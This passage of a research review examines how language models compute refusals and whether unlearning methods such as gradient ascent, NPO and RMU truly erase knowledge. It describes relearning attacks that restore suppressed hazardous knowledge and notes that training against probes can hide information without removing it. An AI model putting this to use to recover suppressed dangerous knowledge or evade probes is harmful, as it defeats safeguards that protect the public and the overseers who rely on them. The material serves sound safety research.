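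The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Weng and colleagues measured the chat models with their chat template and the pretrained models without one. When they used the same input and position in six model pairs, the MLP increase persisted, but its distribution across layers varied. The score also includes only direct contributions to refusal words, so it would miss a gate, as output attribution would.

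Weng and colleagues altered early attention, which shifted the final refusal score. When they then reset the later MLP updates to their original values, much of the shift disappeared. Attention therefore influences refusal largely through the MLP blocks that follow, so a search limited to attention heads will miss a large part of the link between recognition and refusal.

Frank's own figures support this. MLP blocks supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on the 120 varied prompts, and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the activity of the most influential MLP layers changed an internal measure of sensitivity by 5.2 to 8.7 units, compared with about 2 for the attention head L17.H17. An MLP layer is much larger than a head, so the head's smaller effect doesn't mean it is unimportant. Frank has not yet identified what the MLP layers contribute.

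A model may not have a single refusal circuit. *SafeEvo* searched pretrained Llama-3-8B for a small group of MLP neurons that could produce refusals by themselves. The full model already refused 48% of a set of harmful requests. It refused all of them when only 0.74% of its MLP neurons were active, and none when only those neurons were switched off. The test covered only harmful requests, though, and a model with so few active neurons might refuse everything. Separate searches of the same model found groups that overlapped by only 26% on average, which suggests that any published list of safety heads or neurons could be one of several that would work.

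### How the training method changes the circuit

One model can produce refusals in several ways, so different training methods may favour different ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model.

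In each cell of the next table, the left number is the share of disguised harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, and the right is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Pretrained | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
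| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

To find the components responsible for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues replaced each component's activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless ones. An effect of 1 means the swap moves the model all the way from refusing to complying, and a negative effect means the component normally makes refusal less likely.

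In Llama, the strongest component after supervised fine-tuning was a head in layer 30 that suppressed refusals, with an effect of −0.33. After training with reasoning, an MLP block in layer 31 dominated, with an effect of +0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks, and the layer-30 head's effect had weakened to −0.15.

In Gemma, by contrast, every component tested had a moderate positive effect, between 0.24 and 0.47, after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. After training with reasoning, one MLP block had an effect of −0.44, another had +0.25, and all the heads were close to zero. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects regardless of training method. The original model evidently matters as much as the training method.

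Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal computation. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from training with reasoning. But after training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so they refuse later in their output. In six Qwen reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found that MLP blocks added little to the refusal signal during the reasoning and a great deal at the start of the answer. Some of the apparent difference in mechanism may therefore come from when the models refuse.

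Different training data could also explain some of the apparent effect of ORPO. The method needs pairs of better and worse answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. For the supervised methods, they used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary harmless requests.

They also tested which layers offer the most control over refusal. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless prompts differ strongly, reduced harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the later layers with the largest interchange effects reduced them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Strengthening the signal where the model recognises harm thus reduced harmful answers more than steering the components that seem to carry out the refusal. Steering a single head in the Gemma model without reasoning had hardly any effect,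 which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to other components compensating. Similarly, Phi-4-mini kept refusing after Frank altered one head but mostly stopped after Frank altered ten.

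## Training meant to remove knowledge

Refusal training only has to change the model's answers, so it can succeed even if every fact remains in the weights. Unlearning has the stricter aim of removing the facts themselves, so that neither a clever prompt nor a little retraining brings them back. Developers mostly use it to target private data, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. If facts survive training designed to remove them, ordinary refusal training is very unlikely to do so.

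### Three families of methods

Unlearning usually starts with two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give losses for the main methods that are equivalent, for a forget-set text $x$, to

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(x), \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad L_{\text{RMU}} = \sum_t \lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2$$

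where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives the text, and $\rho$ is that probability divided by its value before unlearning.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by lowering the log-probability of the text the model is meant to forget. This value has no lower limit, so GA keeps lowering it at full strength however unlikely the text becomes.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO with only the rejected answers. It lowers the text's log-probability with a gradient weight of $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, where $\rho$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability before NPO training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.2 when each token of a 20-token text is a third as likely as before.

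RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes $h_t$, the activations at each token in a chosen layer, towards a fixed random vector $u$ scaled by $c$. If this works perfectly, later layers receive the same meaningless activations for every question about viruses.

Most methods add a second loss to protect the retain set, but the damage can still be severe. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied all three methods to Pythia-70M, a small model that can recite texts such as the MIT software licence. GA made each token of the memorised texts about $10^{27}$ times less likely, but perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 10,199, so the damage extended well beyond the memorised texts. NPO made each token about 180 million times less likely and raised perplexity to 491. RMU hardly affected recitation but still raised perplexity to 285.

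### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a stricter test, under which the weights left after unlearning should contain no information about the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that year instead, and after successful unlearning it should be impossible to tell from the weights which year was true. If $Y$ is the true answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, their mutual information must be zero, or $I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$.

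Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. For each collection of facts, they made Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 questions each, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The collections included the years of twentieth-century events and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons.

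The split matters because it keeps the retraining from giving away the answers. Learning when the Berlin Wall fell doesn't help anyone date the World Health Organization. The original WMDP questions often relied on the same piece of information, so the researchers removed the overlapping ones. With independent facts, they could also retrain for longer without reteaching the answers. They report

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

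on the held-out group. For facts from pretraining, this was at least 88% for RMU, for gradient ascent with a retain loss, and for training on wrong answers. The rate flatters the recovery a little, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean 61.6%, or 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Most of the knowledge had evidently survived. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

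As a control, they used invented birthdays and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones. In a second check, they made sure that the knowledge was still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

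When the model learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the recovery rate after two of the three unlearning methods was below 35%, close to what the control would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from brief fine-tuning is shallower than knowledge from pretraining. If so, unlearning benchmarks built on invented facts will make the methods look more effective than they are.

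Other researchers have found the same weakness with much less retraining data. In *Erase or Hide?*, models that answered none of the forgotten questions were retrained on a tenth of them, and in the worst case their accuracy on the rest rose above 60%.

### Shared damage and how later methods avoid it

Such easy recovery suggests that the methods were damaging something the facts had in common. Sondej and Yang (2025) tested this idea in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* and found that an update meant to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned Spain's capital 84% as strongly.

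A small example shows why retraining the model on the Spanish fact would then restore the French one. Suppose the model's activity is $(2, 1, 0)$ for the French fact and $(2, 0, 1)$ for the Spanish one. The first number represents what the two facts share, perhaps the idea of a capital city. The strength of each fact is the dot product of its activity with a weight vector $w$, which starts at $(2, 1, 1)$.

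| Step | $w$ | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (2, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Subtract the whole French activity | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Retrain on Spain until it is back at 5 | (1.6, 0, 1.8) | 3.2 | 5 |
| Instead, subtract only what is specific to France | (2, −4, 1) | 0 | 5 |

In the third row, France recovers to 3.2 although the retraining did not include it. In the last row, Spain is undamaged, so retraining on Spain has nothing to correct and France stays at 0.

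Sondej and Yang turned this diagnosis into a method called CIR, which finds the components of the model's activity that many texts share and removes them from both the activity and the gradient before computing each update. They support the diagnosis with 50 unlearning runs, in which progress made before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% generally survived retraining, while later progress was usually reversible. Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5% drop in retained performance.

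Xiao and colleagues added a similar filter to the loss itself, which they call MCU (minor component unlearning). Their theory concerns the principal components of the model's activity, the directions along which it varies most. After $T$ steps of retraining, the share of the unlearning reversed along a component with variance $\sigma^2$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

for some constant $c$. By the time a strong component is 99% restored, one with a hundredth of its variance is only 4.5% restored. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong components, which makes it easy to undo.

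The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the split that Deeb and Roger designed. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning, followed by accuracy after retraining on other facts. "MLP breaking", a method from Sondej and Yang, pushes the output of the MLP blocks away from its original direction.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
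| RMU | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The last method leaves accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and general knowledge almost unchanged (at least 63.8% on a broad exam, against 65.1% originally). RMU lowered the model's score on that exam by 8 to 20 points and still failed the retraining test. The 88% recovery rate therefore applies to the methods of 2024, and the best current ones do far better on the same test. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the same filtering left Sondej and Yang with 144 biology questions, and a fifth of those is fewer than 30.

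It is less clear whether the new methods erase anything. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge if training hid each fact separately, since retraining on some facts would then reveal nothing about the others. CIR and MCU are designed to change only what is specific to each fact, so they are the methods most likely to hide facts this way. A low score after retraining is therefore consistent with both erasure and separate hiding. Decoding the model's internal activity could help distinguish the two, but only if the decoder can't supply the facts itself.

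### Two bits inside and none outside

The theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues guarantees that such hiding is possible. Their lower bound on the information inside the model depends on a signal-to-noise ratio: how widely the sensitive content spreads the activity along a direction $v$, divided by the noise along $v$. With a ratio of 15, the activity carries at least

$$\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + 15) = 2 \text{ bits}$$

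about the content, which is enough to pick out one of four equally likely alternatives. If the output is completely insensitive to $v$ ($\varepsilon = 0$), the next token carries 0 bits about the content, given the context. The hiding need not be perfect. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, noise of variance 1 and normally distributed content, the output carries at most $0.1^2 \times 15 = 0.15$ nats, or about 0.2 bits.

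The two bounds can differ this much because they depend on different parts of the model. The layers below determine how much information reaches $v$, and the output matrix alone determines how visible that information is. Training that changed only the output matrix could therefore hide all the information stored along $v$ without erasing any of it.

The theorem covers only the step from the final activity to the next token. The researchers measured what decoders could recover from trained models, but not how close any model came to $\varepsilon = 0$, so their experiments don't show whether unlearning works this way. Information in a middle layer can also fail to affect the output simply because a later layer ignores or overwrites it.

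The lower bound also has a technical gap, because its measure of spread is zero unless the content varies continuously. If the secret is one of four dates, the formula guarantees nothing, even though four well-separated values along $v$ would still carry almost 2 bits.

### Decoders that write out the answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried their free-text decoders on three benchmarks:

- TOFU consists of questions about invented authors. The forget set in these tests had 400 questions about 20 of them. Decoders recovered more from the hidden activity than the model revealed in its output, for almost every method.
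- MUSE tests news articles, both word for word and through questions. Several methods brought verbatim copying in the output close to zero, but decoders still recovered much of the text from many layers.
- For WMDP biology, the researchers turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones, and a language model graded the answers.

The results on WMDP conflicted most sharply with earlier tests. RMU had looked like the best method there, scoring 31.2% on the multiple-choice questions compared with 42.5% for NPO, and linear probes had found little in its layers. But the free-text decoder recovered more from the RMU model than from the others. A multiple-choice probe only tests whether the correct option ranks highest of four, so scrambling that ranking can make the probe fail without removing the information needed to write an answer.

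A decoder could supply some of these answers itself. Each decoder is a full output matrix, with about 131 million trainable weights for LLaMA2-7B, and trains on a random 80% of the questions. In TOFU, that is roughly 16 of the 20 questions about each author. A decoder that has learned from those where an author was born and what she writes could guess a good deal about the answers to the other four. Deeb and Roger had chosen independent facts to prevent this.

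The verbatim test is harder to explain that way, because a decoder can't learn from 80 articles how a different article continues. But the score measures word overlap with the true continuation, and any fluent news prose will overlap somewhat. A model that scores zero may be producing gibberish, so a decoder could raise the score just by restoring ordinary English.

The researchers report no decoder results for a model that never saw the material. TOFU would make this control easy to run, because its authors are fictional and the model hasn't seen them before fine-tuning. Without it, the decoder results are good evidence that more of the material can be recovered from unlearned models than their output reveals, but they don't measure how much remains.

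### Training against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues also used their decoders to improve unlearning. In PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), decoders on several layers learn to extract the forget set, and the model then trains to make them fail. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_f + \alpha L_r - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\, L_{\text{probe}}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

where $L_f$ is the NPO loss, $L_r$ protects the retain set, $|L_p|$ is the number of layers with decoders, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ stands for the best decoders for the current model. The minus sign rewards the model when even those decoders do badly.

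The table shows scores on the news articles before and after 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forget set. Lower scores mean less leakage. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO without a reference model, and SAM is a version designed to resist retraining.

| Method | Verbatim text | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 0.3, then 41.5 | 41.3, then 50.1 |
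| SimNPO | 13.9, then 78.9 | 47.1, then 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0, then 41.3 | 42.3, then 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9, then 26.8 | 40.1, then 45.3 |

After retraining, PARS leaks about a third less verbatim text than SAM and about a tenth less in answers to questions. The study's introduction gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which don't match its results. The PARS model still leaks a lot, with a leakage score of 80.6 after 64 attempts at each question, compared with 96.4 for the original model. On TOFU, PARS had the lowest score before retraining, at 13.0 compared with 18.6 for NPO, but both scored 20.4 afterward.

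These retraining scores overstate how much of the text the models had kept. The SimNPO model ends at 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so it must have learned some of the text during retraining. The test also lacks the split that Deeb and Roger used, because the retraining examples come from the same forget set used for scoring.

Training against a probe can also make a signal look erased when it is still there. Rupa and Andy trained a model to bring memorised and ordinary texts together along the direction that a probe uses. In one small network, a new probe was then right only 18.9% of the time at the deepest layer. With two classes, reversing every answer would be right 81.1% of the time, so training had reversed the signal without removing it.

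### A secret that returns in one step

Rupa and Andy also report the fastest recovery. They trained a four-layer transformer to recite a secret, edited it until it stopped, and retrained it on the secret. They counted the retraining steps until the model again gave the secret a probability above 90%.

| Part of the model they edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Attention value matrix | 1 |
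| MLP block | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP block | 3 |
| Embeddings | 2 |

The researchers retrained the model on the secret, so its return in one step doesn't establish their conclusion that it was never removed. A network that had never seen the secret might also learn one short string in a few steps, and the researchers don't report how long that takes. The embedding results also weaken that conclusion. Zeroing the embeddings of the secret's tokens was the only intervention that brought both recitation and the probe down to chance, yet an edit to the embeddings took only two steps to undo.

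Their second retraining test did include a never-trained control, a network with random starting weights. They trained the edited model and the control for 50 steps on background text that never contained the secret. The edited model's probability of reciting the secret stayed below 0.3%, and the control's stayed below 1.6%. By this test, the edited model was indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on the secret.

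The rest of their evidence for retention comes from probes that distinguish memorised texts from similar ones. On the small network, such a probe still scored 100% after each of five unlearning methods, but it had only one memorised text to learn from. In the larger models, the probes work on texts they haven't seen, but they detect only that a text is familiar. Removing the direction that the probe used at one layer of Pythia-70M hardly affected the model's ability to recite. Conversely, a model could still register a passage as familiar after losing the passage itself.

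### Models that never read the material

A model that never learned the knowledge is the clearest baseline for judging whether training has removed it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered text. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Removing these documents didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

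The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered subject. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained models on harmless Wikipedia articles, which contain almost nothing about the tested facts. A model protected by circuit breaking, a method that pushes hidden activity on harmful text away from its original direction, quickly regained its knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models gained none. The circuit-broken model must have kept the facts, since the retraining data didn't provide them.

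These models also show that a multiple-choice score can rise without any knowledge of the subject. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. One attack that altered hidden activity did well on multiple-choice questions even against the filtered models, but failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Training on deliberately false biology often raised scores too. Better guessing could therefore account for part of the recovery in any multiple-choice test. But it can't explain most of what Deeb and Roger found, because the answer options for their questions about historical events are years, which are all the same length, and the best later methods stay near 25% after the same retraining.

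Filtering training data removes facts from a model but not its ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered about as well as an unfiltered one. Models trained with circuit breaking often still failed. A model that only lacked the facts would have read them from the passage, so circuit breaking seems to disrupt how the model processes the subject instead of deleting what it knows. The same test could be a useful check on any unlearning method, because a model that has only forgotten a fact should still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it.

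### Starting again from fresh weights

Filtering requires a developer to know before pretraining what the model shouldn't learn. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get the same result after pretraining. They first asked whether training a model to behave exactly as if it had never learned something would be enough to remove the knowledge. (This is not the Lee who studied toxicity in GPT-2.)

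They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' probabilities were nearly identical. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. Finally, they retrained all three on Korean for 500 steps.

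The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the network that had started from random weights, which learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. A second experiment, in which the models were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, had the same result. The two copies behaved alike before retraining, so the difference must come from what remained in the old weights. This is the best evidence in the unlearning literature that a model can keep an ability even when its output matches that of a model without it, because the control never had the ability and the researchers could measure how closely the outputs matched.

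It also explains a result from Rupa and Andy. As in the bilingual experiment, they started from the old weights, training a network that had memorised secrets to imitate one that hadn't. The trained network's recitation dropped to almost zero, but a probe for memorised text still scored 92.2% on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the network it imitated.

Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, can produce a model that lacks the knowledge only if the copy starts untrained. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods, all of which were easy to reverse, and then distilled each suppressed model into a new network. The new networks relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A suppressed ability doesn't show in the outputs, so the new network has nothing to copy it from. Distillation helped less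 when the suppression was poor. In arithmetic, for example, it helped less after RMU, which left 6.8% accuracy on the operations to be forgotten and only 62% on those to be kept, than after a better method, which left 1.3% and 80%.

Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the suppressed weights with

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

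where $N$ is random noise, and then distils the suppressed model into the damaged copy. With $\alpha = 0$ the copy keeps its old weights, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance to relearning and took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

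After long training on English alone, Luo and colleagues' bilingual model lost nearly all its advantage in relearning French. UNDO gets a similar result faster by deliberately damaging the weights, but so far only in small models where the knowledge to remove is clearly separate from the knowledge to keep. On WMDP, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning but lowered performance on a general knowledge test by about 5%, a tradeoff similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little text to repair the damage, only 0.015% as much as the model's original pretraining used.
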